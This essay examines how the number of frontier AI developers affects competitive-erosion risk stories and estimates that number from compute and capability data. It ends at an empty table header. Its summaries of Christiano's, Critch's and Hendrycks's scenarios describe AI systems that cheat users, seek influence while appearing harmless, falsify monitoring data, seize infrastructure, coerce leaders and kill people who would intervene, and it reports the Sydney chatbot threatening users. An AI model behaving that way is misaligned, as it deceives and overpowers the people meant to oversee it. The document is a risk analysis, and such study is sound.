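# How the Number of Frontier AI Developers Affects the Risk of Competitive Erosion

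## What competitive-erosion stories say and who competes in them

Competitive erosion is the gradual loss of safety standards or human control because whoever holds back loses ground to rivals. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) usually present it as a story in which many firms and states adopt AI systems, each for sensible reasons, and those that keep people in charge fall behind. After some years, nobody can take back the control that everybody gradually gave away. In the older kind of AI catastrophe story, one very capable system turns on its makers and seizes power. In competitive-erosion stories, people lose control without any machine rebelling, and no company deserves most of the blame.

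Competitive erosion requires rivals, so the number of rivals ought to matter. The stories describe competition among firms in nearly every industry, but since 2023 only a handful of frontier developers (organisations that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of the day) have trained the most capable models. That small number could make catastrophe more likely, less likely, or hardly change its likelihood. The effect depends on who is competing and what they give up to keep competing, and the stories are often vague on both.

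### The production web

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the version that later accounts most resemble. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells several variants of one story, the production web. Variant 1a begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology companies use it to build "management assistant" software, which analyses a company's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can do nearly all of their work, even settling some disputes among staff. The tools spread through almost every industry, and companies that still make decisions without them begin to fall behind.

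The most automated companies close deals fastest and begin trading with one another. A cluster of firms in materials, construction, real estate and utilities, joined by manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, becomes able to run with no outside input. Human staff leave with generous severance pay, and goods become very cheap. The firms abandon ordinary banks as too slow and switch to digital currencies, so regulators lose the paper trail. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Courts have little basis to intervene, because antitrust law focuses on consumer welfare and consumers are doing well. By the time people agree that something has gone wrong, they depend too heavily on the companies' facilities to shut them down, and the facilities are too well defended. The companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen,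 and humanity dies out.

The story doesn't fully explain this ending. Software that faithfully served a company's shareholders would presumably not use up the oxygen they need to live. In Critch's text, the companies' real objectives are encoded in large, opaque networks of parameters that developers tuned for productive business practice early in the software boom. This sounds like an ordinary defect, in which the software pursues something close to what its owners want and the gap widens as it gains power. Competition then explains only why the owners kept running defective software. But the plot also fits software that does roughly what its board asks, while the board keeps cutting back supervision because check-ins slow the company down, even though it wishes every other board would stop doing the same. The number of independent software suppliers matters under the first reading, and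 the number of firms competing for the same customers matters under the second.

### Why it does not depend on any one actor

Critch deliberately varied the plot. In variant 1b, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In 1c, some banks automate instead of losing the companies' business, and governments demand more detailed reports. In 1d, which is much faster, self-running organisations that trade in a new digital currency replace ordinary companies, and the world is beyond rescue some time after the second year begins. The ending and the pressure to produce are the same in every variant. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that continues whichever actor carries out each step.

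Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the distracted walker catches up later, which makes the process robust. The person at the front may change several times, which makes it agent-agnostic. He adds that keeping one particular walker away from the restaurant is sometimes harder than talking the whole group out of going.

Competitive pressure has the same effect on companies, and Critch describes it as a control loop. A firm that slows down loses business to a faster firm, so the economy as a whole stays on course even when individual members try to leave it. He concludes that aligning or shutting down individual AI systems or companies would not be enough to avert the outcome. Critch favours giving every actor strong preferences against pushing humans aside, but he thinks the world arguably also needs to reduce the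 pressure itself to a "tolerable" level, which he does not specify.

The argument is persuasive where substitutes are plentiful. In Critch's story, the process is hard to stop because companies in nearly every industry can take the place of a firm that hesitates. Frontier model development may not be as hard to stop if only a few organisations can do it. With three developers, for example, two deciding to hold back could nearly end the work.

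### Later tellings, and a complaint about them

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of society-wide AI risks, reduces the production web to four steps. AI spreads while it is helping its users. Institutions hand over control because automated ones act faster and prefer to deal with one another. People fail to agree on when and how much to slow down. Finally, the companies form a closed loop in which nothing about producing or selling gives them a reason to protect human wellbeing. Critch and Russell file the story under "diffusion of responsibility", harm from technology for which no single party is mainly accountable. Their real-world precedent is the flash crash of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and erased more than a trillion dollars from the US stock market in minutes. The crash is a fair example of this kind of harm, but it is weaker evidence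 for slow erosion because it was sudden and people were able to reverse it.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) gave a fuller reason why people might lose control even without a sudden jump in AI capability. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well partly because all three needed human work and participation. Tax-funded governments, for instance, have had to keep taxpayers reasonably content. Once machines can do the work, this incentive to serve people weakens. Companies that keep strict human oversight are then at a disadvantage against companies that cede control, and eventually lose their place to them. Kulveit and colleagues also think this competitive pressure spreads, because firms that profit from automation can use the money to influence the laws and public attitudes that might have restrained them.

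Petr Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such stories are sociologically thin because society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He points out that their feedback loops all make matters worse, whereas past technologies have provoked resistance, political movements and reversals. His targets are Kulveit and colleagues and one other author, and the criticism is a good objection to treating the slide as the default. It applies less to the production web. In variant 1c, people do demand a shutdown, but governments find that they could achieve one only through civil war with the companies and everyone who depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues also ask why people would not simply notice and coordinate. Their answer is that pressure spreads from one system to another. None of them settles how strong the opposition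 would be. That may itself depend on the number of companies, since a public that wants to stop something can more easily find five companies than fifty thousand.

### Three layers of competitors

"Competition" in these stories covers contests among three sets of rivals. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) discusses them under separate headings, a separation worth keeping.

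Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, compete to have the most capable model. A developer can go faster by cutting safety work, including time spent testing a model before release. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect developers with rigorous safety procedures to be slower and so risk losing out. They cite Microsoft's launch of an AI-powered search engine in February 2023, where its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that "a race starts today". Within weeks, the company's chatbot had threatened users.

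Adopting firms run their businesses with AI models, which they usually buy from a frontier developer. An insurer or a freight company competes in its ordinary market and gives up human staff and human decision-making. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a company that declines to adopt AI to a clothing maker that keeps manual looms while competitors use industrial ones.

States compete for investment and for security. Competition for investment can lead them to give up regulation. In variant 1c of the production web, some countries loosen their rules to attract automated companies, and stricter countries either follow or decline in importance. Competition for security can lead states to give up human command over weapons. In a story by Hendrycks and his co-authors, military leaders hand more and more of the power to retaliate to AI systems. All of them would prefer a world with less automation,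 but none trusts the other side to refrain. A false alarm then starts a war that is over before anyone understands how it began.

Critch's production web story begins with competing software makers but mostly drops them within a few sentences. Because the researchers publish the algorithm, anyone can build on it, and no supplier can deny a customer access. The pressure that removes human control operates among adopting firms, while states fail to keep up. A small number of frontier developers therefore does not by itself contradict the story, since three developers could sell to a hundred thousand firms that compete as fiercely as any in it. But the small number does change how adopting firms get their AI, which the story passes over.

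### Terms for describing the competition

A multipolar world has several powerful AI-equipped actors, and a unipolar world has one. If the United States and China each commanded AI systems of similar strength, the world would be multipolar. A field of three to six developers is also multipolar. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, calls the unipolar extreme a singleton, which he defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. Critch suspects that runaway industrial growth is more likely in a multipolar world, because competition selects for whoever produces fastest, though he grants that a singleton could also cause it.

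In a race to the bottom, each competitor lowers its safety level because the others have done so or might. This can happen with only two main rivals, as in the aircraft industry. Boeing rushed out an updated airliner to compete with Airbus, and Hendrycks and colleagues link that rush to inadequate testing of a new flight-control system and two crashes that killed 346 people. They chose the case to illustrate the danger, so it doesn't show how often such rivalries end that way. Critch classes a race to the bottom among AI companies as an agent-agnostic process, but notes research finding that some industries have raced to the top or to the middle.

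A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Suppose that two developers each choose between long and short safety testing. If both choose long testing, each earns 3. If both choose short testing, each earns 2. If only one chooses short testing, it earns 4 and the other earns 1. Each developer earns more with short testing whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose it, even though both would earn more if they both chose long testing.

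If the developer that cuts testing alone earns 2.5 instead of 4, perhaps because customers distrust a hasty product, long testing on both sides also becomes an equilibrium, since neither developer would gain by switching. Short testing on both sides remains an equilibrium, because a developer that expects its rival to cut will still cut. Trust would be enough to keep both careful in this version, whereas with the original payoffs they would need some way to punish whoever cheats. The automated-warfare story doesn't include enough detail to tell which of these positions its generals are in.

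Hazard is the rate at which a catastrophe occurs, given that it has not occurred yet. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan considers a hazard of 1 percent a month lasting for a year, which adds up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12. The probability of catastrophe is then 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. This is slightly below 12 percent because a catastrophe can happen only once. The same hazard lasting ten years would give about 70 percent, so a low monthly rate can be worse than a high one that lasts only a short time.

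### Five ways in which the number could matter

The number of frontier developers could change the chance of catastrophe by five routes. They need not all push in the same direction.

- The chance that at least one developer fails. Every organisation that trains a dangerous model is one more place where an accident can start. How much each extra developer adds depends on whether developers fail independently of one another or for the same reasons.
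- The pressure to cut safety. More rivals may mean less time for caution. They may also leave each developer with so poor a chance of winning that the race is hardly worth running recklessly, so the direction is not obvious in advance.
- The chance of agreeing to slow down. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) is a mathematical treatment of when profit-maximising firms could do this without government intervention. It has two firms; a larger group has more members to persuade and to watch.
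- The hold over adopting firms. If many thousands of companies buy their AI from a few suppliers, those suppliers could attach conditions to its use that no single customer would accept alone. They could also pass one flaw on to every customer at once.
- The persistence of the number. A field of five developers this year could be a field of twenty, or of one, a decade from now. Hazard accumulates for as long as the danger lasts, and the production web takes years to close, so the number of developers on any one date covers only a small part of the exposure.

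## How many developers, firms and states the stories assume

Competitive-erosion stories seldom specify how many developers, firms or states are involved. Their wording usually implies a minimum, because "competing companies" means at least two and "some countries" means more than one. The number in the text can also be larger than the plot requires. For example, a story may include many software makers even though it would end the same way if one of them sold to everybody.

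### The production web and the flash war

Critch's variant 1a begins with "various competing tech companies" selling the management software to firms "in nearly every industry." He says little else about the number of developers. He treats governments and regulators as one group that loses track of what the companies are doing, so 1a doesn't require rivalry among states.

The number of software makers grows during the story. A company in the production web that started as a customer writes a new version of the software, which can do engineering work and upgrade the original. In 1b, the software makers start with coding assistants instead. Some customers use these to build automated negotiators, and a company in the web later writes a program that decides what to build next and has the coding software build it. In both variants, adopting firms become suppliers by extending software they already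 have. That is much easier than training a frontier model from scratch, so neither variant shows that the number of frontier developers would grow.

States begin to compete in 1c, where "some countries" loosen their rules and draw automated companies away from stricter countries. Two countries are enough for this to work. This competition is one way for governments to lose control, but the plot doesn't depend on it. Story 1a reaches the same ending without it, and Critch comments that it doesn't matter how or when governments and banks fall behind, as long as they eventually do.

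Variant 1d starts with a single developer. On day 1, a fictional company called CoinMart launches a digital currency and, to encourage transactions, releases free, open-source bargaining software. Programmers use it to build decentralised autonomous organisations, self-running programs that arrange business deals and take a share of the profits in the currency. Five exist by day 30 and dozens by day 60. They buy computing power to improve their bargaining, and many start AI research programmes, so in this variant the customers become AI developers. By day 150 they have arrangements with almost every major company. By the start of the second year, one of them has persuaded every nuclear-armed country to disarm, partly by sending armed drones to visit the leaders.

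Three of the organisations then cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. One pulls ahead, but they agree to divide the planet and the space above it into three sectors to avoid a conflict. The three organisations are few enough to reach an agreement, but people don't benefit because they aren't party to it.

The ending doesn't depend on there being three factories. Each factory produces five more a day until it runs out of resources. If each lasted a single day, one factory would have nearly ten million descendants on the tenth day, and starting with three factories instead of one would reach any given total only about sixteen hours sooner. The most important decision in 1d comes much earlier, when the one original developer gives its software away.

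Critch's flash war has two countries and mentions no firms or other developers. Country A and Country B each build AI systems to monitor the other's weapons, hoping to deter an attack. The systems retaliate automatically in one version, while in the other people watch the systems' reports under public orders to retaliate. Country A's system malfunctions, and in both versions the resulting war kills everyone. Critch grants that more reliable detectors would make the accident less likely, but he puts much of the blame on the practice of deterring major threats with major threats, which requires an enemy. He also sketches a slow war that needs two sides, each reluctantly building more and more lethal robots until no people are left.

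### Christiano's two stories

In *What failure looks like*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) tells two stories that involve many more actors but almost no developers. He starts from the claim that machine learning helps far more with goals people can easily measure than with goals they can't. A police force can use it to reduce complaints, but the system eventually does so by suppressing complaints and hiding failures. Similar problems arise when corporations pursue profits, investors pursue paper wealth, and legislators pursue the appearance of helping constituents. People correct each measure as it goes wrong, until the corrections become too complex for human reasoning and they automate those too.

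After that, large-scale attempts at repair run into "millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals". This number, the largest in any of the stories, refers to AI systems operating in the economy, regardless of who trained them. Christiano writes that "some states" may try to stop, but they quickly fall behind economically and militarily.

The second half of *What failure looks like* concerns AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. Such a system does well in training because that helps it gain influence. It stays useful and appears harmless until a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack sets off failures in many automated systems at once, and people can't recover. Christiano comes closest to specifying the number of developers when he writes that, if AI improves fast enough, he expects essentially the same problems to arise "within an AI lab rather than across the world". One developer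 would then be enough, even if no firms had adopted its AI.

Competition also plays a different role in his account than in the production web. He argues that influence-seeking patterns can come to dominate a complex system unless competition or a deliberate effort suppresses them. He means competition among the patterns, so it doesn't follow that more developers would be safer. But it does mean that not all these stories assume that more rivalry brings more danger.

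Christiano (2021), in *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, names two states, the United States and China, and mentions one company, Amazon, in passing. In the story, AI systems run factories, warehouses and construction, and investors fear missing the boom. The systems also design new AI systems, test variations and order giant computing clusters. This is the work of a frontier developer, but Christiano doesn't say which organisation, if any, is in charge of it.

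People soon can't judge a factory design or an investment on its merits, so they judge by results. When systems cheat, people add auditors, cameras and satellites, and penalise any fraud they discover later. Over time, machines take over building and maintaining this monitoring equipment. It finally fails in a way that no report shows. Machines seize the sensors and data centres, falsify the data to show good news for ever, and stop or kill the people who would intervene.

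For a long stretch of the story, people could still shut everything down. They don't, because any country that did so alone would be resigning itself to "military irrelevance". American officials already think that being even a few years behind China would make the United States irrelevant. The plot therefore needs two states, but it would not have to change if each had only one developer.

Christiano ends with a list of ways to vary the story, covering how AI systems generalise from their training, how competent society is, how well safety research goes, and whether the change takes three months, three years or thirty. He includes rivalry between the United States and China, because it could lead to very fast adoption, but not the number of developers. He doesn't offer the story as a forecast. In it, alignment is harder, the outcome is worse and society copes better than he expects.

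### Hendrycks, Kulveit and *AI 2027*

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety tells two stories in which the number of developers plays a part, one optimistic and one less so. In the optimistic story, a laboratory called OpenMind finds a simple algorithm for human-level AI and sells it to governments and corporations at a reasonable price. This discourages others from developing their own, and OpenMind comes to dominate AI as Google dominates search. Its researchers are trustworthy and have thought hard about safety, so most or all AI agents serve people well. Hendrycks considers this scenario highly improbable.

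In the less optimistic story, "different companies will use different AI models", and users give each agent its own goals and limits. Some irresponsible corporations replace "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law". Their agents generally do better than the others because they have more options, and competitors copy successful designs. Hendrycks argues that natural selection will then act on AI, since it requires only that agents differ, that new agents resemble earlier ones, and that some kinds spread faster than others.

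None of these conditions requires many developers. Customers who adapt one model to different purposes would produce plenty of variation themselves. Loosening the rule about the law is also a customer's decision, and OpenMind's customers could presumably make it too. The optimistic story goes well only because OpenMind keeps control over what its customers' agents are like and because its researchers are good people. Hendrycks changes both the number of laboratories and their quality, so a reader can't tell how much of the difference in outcome comes from the number. A single careless laboratory that dominated the market might do as badly as many competing ones.

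In *Gradual Disempowerment*, the pressure to replace people falls on "decision-makers at all levels". Kulveit and colleagues base the economic part of their argument on wages. Labour has received around 60 percent of US output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of that output. Without wages, and without much more redistribution, people could buy far less. One reason they give for adopting AI is that anyone with enough computing power can copy an AI system, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Copies of one model could replace workers as thoroughly as copies of twenty different models.

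Having fewer developers might, however, change who ends up with power. Kulveit and colleagues note that existing debate often focuses on AI concentrating power in a small group of people, and they add the possibility that people effectively hand much of it to AI systems. A single developer seems to make the first outcome more likely, though it doesn't rule out the second.

Products from separate developers can behave alike. In early 2023, a Microsoft chatbot with a volatile personality that called itself Sydney threatened users. Accounts of it spread online and entered the training data of later models. Models from other vendors, such as Llama 3.1 405B, now slip into Sydney-like behaviour after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, but the example suggests that the number of vendors may overstate the number of independent systems.

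Unlike most of these stories, the 2025 scenario *AI 2027* names its developers and builds its plot around them. The fictional American company OpenBrain leads, with rivals "3–9 months behind". Its latest public model took about fifty times as much computation to train as GPT-4, and other companies are spending heavily on data centres to try to keep up. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research, mainly for its own use. It wants to win "twin arms races", against China and against its American competitors.

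In a footnote, *AI 2027* counts DeepSeek, Tencent, Alibaba and others as having strong AI projects in China, but the story follows one invented company, DeepCent, to avoid singling out a real one. The scenario therefore assumes one leader, several American followers and at least three Chinese projects, although its plot is close to a contest between two developers.

*SE Gyges response to AI 2027* objects that the scenario erases every competitor except OpenAI, which Gyges identifies with OpenBrain, and makes an arms race with a Chinese company its main conflict. The first complaint goes too far, since the American followers are there at the start and are one of OpenBrain's reasons to hurry. The second describes the plot fairly. Merging the Chinese companies also removes any competition among them, which makes the race look simpler than the writers think it is.

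### The head count

Only Christiano and Hendrycks describe a case in which a single developer can determine the outcome. For the other stories, the last column of the table is a judgement based on the plot.

| Story | Developers | Adopting firms | States | Would the ending change with fewer developers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critch, production web 1a | "Various competing tech companies"; one customer later writes its own version | Firms in nearly every industry | Governments as one group | Probably not, if those left sell to everyone |
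| Critch, 1b | As in 1a, selling coding tools; customers write more software | As in 1a | As in 1a | Probably not |
| Critch, 1c | As in 1a | As in 1a, plus automated banks | At least two, with looser and stricter rules | Probably not |
| Critch, 1d | One at first; many of the organisations later do AI research | Five organisations, then dozens; three divide the Earth | All nuclear-armed states, which give up their weapons | Only if the first developer never releases its software |
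| Critch, flash war | None mentioned | None | Two | No |
| *What failure looks like* | None named; one laboratory if progress is fast | Corporations and public bodies, with "millions of optimizers" | Several; some try to stop | No |
| *Another (outer) alignment failure story* | None named; AI designs AI | An automated economy | Two main rivals | Probably not, while both states keep racing |
| Hendrycks, optimistic story | One dominant laboratory | Corporations and governments | Number open | Already at one; it ends well |
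| Hendrycks, less optimistic story | Several; number open | Many, with their own versions of agents | Rival countries and militaries | Possibly, if one careful developer could control how customers use its models |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Number open | Firms in general | States in general | Probably not, though a few people might hold more of the power |
| *AI 2027* | One leader, several followers and a Chinese rival | In the background | Two | Probably, if the close rivals disappeared |

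### Where the crowd is

Most of these stories involve many firms adopting AI but don't specify the number of developers. Similarly, a later classification of AI risks, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), labels gradual loss of control "multi-agent", but the agents are AI systems embedded throughout society, and the argument doesn't depend on how many companies built them. The paper traces a path from capable AI, to its widespread use, to people who lose their jobs and can't afford to live. It places much of the work of managing this risk downstream of the developers, in how society integrates AI and whether people's needs are met.

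Two texts are exceptions because their arguments depend on the number of developers. Hendrycks's safe world has exactly one dominant developer. In *AI 2027* the developers are themselves the competitors, and OpenBrain would have much less reason to rush without DeepCent and the American developers trailing it. Critch's story 1a is a partial exception because the word "competing" implies more than one supplier, though the rivalry between suppliers soon drops out of the plot.

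Critch's story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* depends heavily on many firms adopting AI. In a review beneath it, one reader objects that Critch has a large part of the economy always making the most efficient change, when big companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may rebel. This objection is strongest in industries with a handful of secure firms, where a manager who keeps people in charge may lose some profit without losing the company. Critch's assumption is more reasonable where thousands of small firms compete on price.

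### Whether developers are interchangeable

Several of the writers not only leave the number of developers open but also write as though another developer could always take one's place. Hendrycks argues that even if some developers build altruistic AI, "others will build less altruistic agents" that outcompete it. He assumes that another developer exists, is less careful and is capable enough to win. That is fairly safe to assume in a field of hundreds, but in a field of five it is a claim about particular organisations and could be false.

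Critch says more explicitly that it makes no difference which companies or AI systems outpace governments and banks. He applies the same idea to races to the bottom among AI companies, which again require at least one capable rival that lets its safety standards slip.

The number of actors able to perform each step in a process can matter even when it makes no difference which of them does. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, whom Critch credits with input on the concept, allows for this. Writing as tkgilbert, he says that roles such as producer and consumer explain these failures better than the choices of particular firms do, but the first thing he lists to examine in a market's structure is whether there are monopolies. In Critch's example of a group walking to a restaurant, it hardly matters who leads a party of eight. But if only two people are walking and one stops, the other may well stop too.

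Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* also treats developers as alike, but it assumes they are all careful. In the story, nobody deploys sloppily trained systems any more, because everyone knows that such a system will immediately cheat its user to get a good training reward. A single reckless developer would make this assumption false, so it is more plausible with five developers than with fifty.

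## Counting frontier developers since 2023

The number of frontier developers depends on how near the frontier a developer must be to count. Nearness can be measured by test scores or computing power, and either measure needs a cutoff. Reasonable choices of measure and cutoff give anywhere from two developers to about twenty.

### Developers that have set a record

The strictest count includes only developers whose model was the best available when it came out. The Epoch Capabilities Index makes this count possible by combining a model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests of skills such as mathematics and programming) into one score. Epoch AI, the research organisation that produces the index, gives GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, a score of 126. The highest score in its data of 1 September 2026 is 162, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

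Eighteen models had the highest score on the day they came out. OpenAI made thirteen of them, Anthropic three and Google two. No other developer has set a record since GPT-4. SpaceXAI, which the index lists as xAI, came closest in July 2025 with Grok 4, which scored 146.9 when the record was 147.5.

Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led for about a year and that no later model has led for much more than three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands seventeen times since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. These changes make the field look more open than it is, because only nine of them gave the lead to a different developer. In many of the others, one OpenAI model replaced another. Going by release dates, OpenAI has held the top score for about 80 percent of the time since GPT-4 came out, Anthropic for 16 percent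 and Google for 3 percent.

Some records were also set by margins smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Claude 3 Opus took the lead from GPT-4 by 0.3 points, while the 90 percent interval for its score ran from 122 to 129. The index can include only models with published results, so a developer that kept its best model for internal research, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*, could be well ahead without setting a record.

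### Developers with the most computing power

Computing power gives some idea of which developers could set a record, whether or not they have. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five developers at the end of 2025, measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak speed of one Nvidia H100 chip, so Google's TPUv7 chip, for example, counts as about 2.3. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the medians.

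| Developer | Median, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Share of the five | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28.4% | 0.081 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 25.8% | 0.067 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19.4% | 0.038 |
| Meta | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16.3% | 0.026 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10.0% | 0.010 |

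Either OpenAI or Google DeepMind could have been the leader. The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are especially wide because their parent companies own enormous numbers of chips that they also use for other things, so outsiders have to guess how many go to the AI laboratory. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent it from cloud companies.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) counts as frontier developers both those with the most computing power and those with less that are still competitive in capability, such as the leading Chinese laboratories. Its list has five names partly because it starts with the largest American developers, the industry its researchers know better. Five is therefore a minimum for the number of frontier developers under its own definition.

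The gap in computing power between first and fifth place is large, but it is less than a year's growth. OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. SpaceXAI, in fifth place at the end of 2025, had about 1.6 times as much as OpenAI had a year earlier. In 2025 OpenAI used only roughly half of its computing power for research and training, and the rest to serve customers.

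### The effective number

Counting five developers gives SpaceXAI the same weight as OpenAI. Economists often use the effective number of competitors instead, which gives more weight to larger ones. It equals one divided by the sum of the competitors' squared market shares. Two developers with half the market each give 1 ÷ (0.25 + 0.25) = 2. If one has 90 percent and the other 10 percent, the result is 1 ÷ (0.81 + 0.01), or about 1.2.

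For the five developers in the table, the squares sum to 0.222, so the effective number is 4.5. If all five true values lie within their uncertainty intervals, the effective number is between about 3.6 and 4.9.

Including the missing developers wouldn't greatly change the effective number either. If ten more organisations each had 100,000 H100-equivalents, roughly what OpenAI had at the end of 2023, the plain count would triple to fifteen, but the effective number would only rise to 6.0. Giving small developers little weight is sensible when the question is who dominates. But it makes the effective number a poor guide to how many places an accident could start, because a developer with a hundredth of the computing power might have much more than a hundredth of the chance of an accident.

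### Developers within a few months of the record

Another test asks how far behind the leader each developer is. For each one, take its best model so far and check whether it equals the record from three, six or twelve months earlier. Applied to the index on 1 September 2026, the test gives these results:

- With a three-month cut-off, only OpenAI and Anthropic qualify.
- A six-month cut-off adds Google and two Chinese developers, Moonshot and Alibaba, for a total of five.
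- A twelve-month cut-off adds SpaceXAI, Meta, the American start-up Thinking Machines, and two more Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Z.ai, for a total of ten.

The count is sensitive to the six-month cut-off. A five-month cut-off would leave two developers and a seven-month cut-off would leave eight. Six developers have scores within 1.2 points of the six-month mark, which is about a month of progress, since the record has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. SpaceXAI misses the mark by 0.07 points. I would describe the field in September 2026 as two leaders, six developers about half a year behind them, and two others nine to eleven months behind.

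At the end of 2025 the count was clearer, because any cut-off from five to eight months left only OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

The scores also change over time, because Epoch AI fits them all together and new results can shift a model's score even when its own data haven't changed. Meta's Muse Spark stood at 155.1 in an edition from spring 2026 and at 152.6 in September, a drop equal to about two months of progress. Developers can also tune models to do well on particular benchmarks, which makes their scores overstate their capabilities.

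### The open-weight and Chinese lag

Much of the discussion about who is close to the frontier concerns open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that others can run and modify them. Many of the strongest come from China. Epoch AI found that from January 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its capability index. A gain of 8 points usually takes nearly seven months. The leading models improved unusually quickly in early 2026, which may explain part of the difference between the two estimates.

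According to Epoch AI, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and December 2025, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, a little over four months after OpenAI passed its score, so its gap was near the low end of that range.

The lag looks somewhat longer in cyber capability, the skill of finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in June 2026. The model performed about as well on narrow tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, but was closer to Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November, on longer simulated attacks. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had measured internally for earlier models.

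CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models, agreed that GLM-5.2 probably had the highest cyber capability of any open-weight model at its release, but judged it "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* put the cyber lag of Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 at six to seven months. These results don't show whether the gap is still narrowing, because AISI and Epoch AI use different tests.

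### A legal threshold

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The act's strictest requirements apply only to developers whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

Public estimates of training compute are too incomplete and uncertain to give a reliable count of frontier developers. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceXAI's Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 operations, which is above the threshold, and that OpenAI's GPT-5 used 6.6 × 10^25, which is below it. It labels both figures speculative and has no estimate for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

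Fleet size is more informative. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at a precision common in training. Running at a third of that speed, SpaceXAI's 615,000 H100-equivalents would reach 10^26 operations in about six days. Even OpenAI's late-2023 fleet would get there in about five weeks. All five developers in the compute table have probably crossed the threshold, and they or their parent companies have ample revenue.

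Chinese developers may fall outside the California definition. Estimates of the training compute for models such as DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max range from 4 × 10^24 to 1.5 × 10^25 operations, about one twenty-fifth to one seventh of its threshold. Newer models may have used much more. But if Moonshot and Alibaba still train with this little compute, the definition leaves out two developers that the six-month test includes.

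### Why another measure finds twenty developers

*Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper by Akimitsu (2026) on the AI supply chain, found far less concentration among developers. It measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which competition authorities use. The index is the same sum of squared shares multiplied by 10,000, so dividing 10,000 by the index gives the effective number of developers. US merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

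| What the shares measure | Index | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of five developers, December 2025 | 2,219 | 4.5 |
| Frontier model releases, 2025 | about 490 | about 20 |
| Usage on one routing platform, July 2026 | 1,149 | 8.7 |
| Records on the Epoch Capabilities Index since March 2023 | 5,617 | 1.8 |

The release figure is low because Akimitsu counts 164 frontier models in 2025 and weights them equally, regardless of capability. Only seven models set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index that year. A developer that publishes many modest models gets a larger share of releases than one that publishes a single very strong model. The figure reflects how many organisations can produce a notable model, which is clearly many more than five.

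The usage figure comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to models from many developers. It doesn't count use of ChatGPT or purchases made directly from OpenAI. Chinese developers account for about 66 percent of activity on OpenRouter, but according to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together. OpenRouter's customers are evidently unusual, perhaps because they are more willing to switch to a cheaper model. Akimitsu describes the usage figure as a snapshot and a proxy. It may also understate concentration slightly, because the calculation leaves out the small providers' squared shares.

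Akimitsu concludes that models are the least concentrated part of the AI supply chain. That is reasonable if the concern is customer choice, but less convincing as a description of who can push the frontier forward, since the compute index for the five developers is above the 1,800 mark. That index is somewhat too high because it leaves out all other developers. Adding the ten hypothetical developers would lower it to about 1,660, still more than three times the release figure.

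### Counts for each year

The next table shows the results of the record and closeness tests for each year. The last column instead counts the developers that had ever matched o1, the OpenAI model that held the record at the end of 2024 with a score of 142.7.

| Date | Developers that set a record that year | Within 3 months | Within 6 months | Within 12 months | Had matched o1 |
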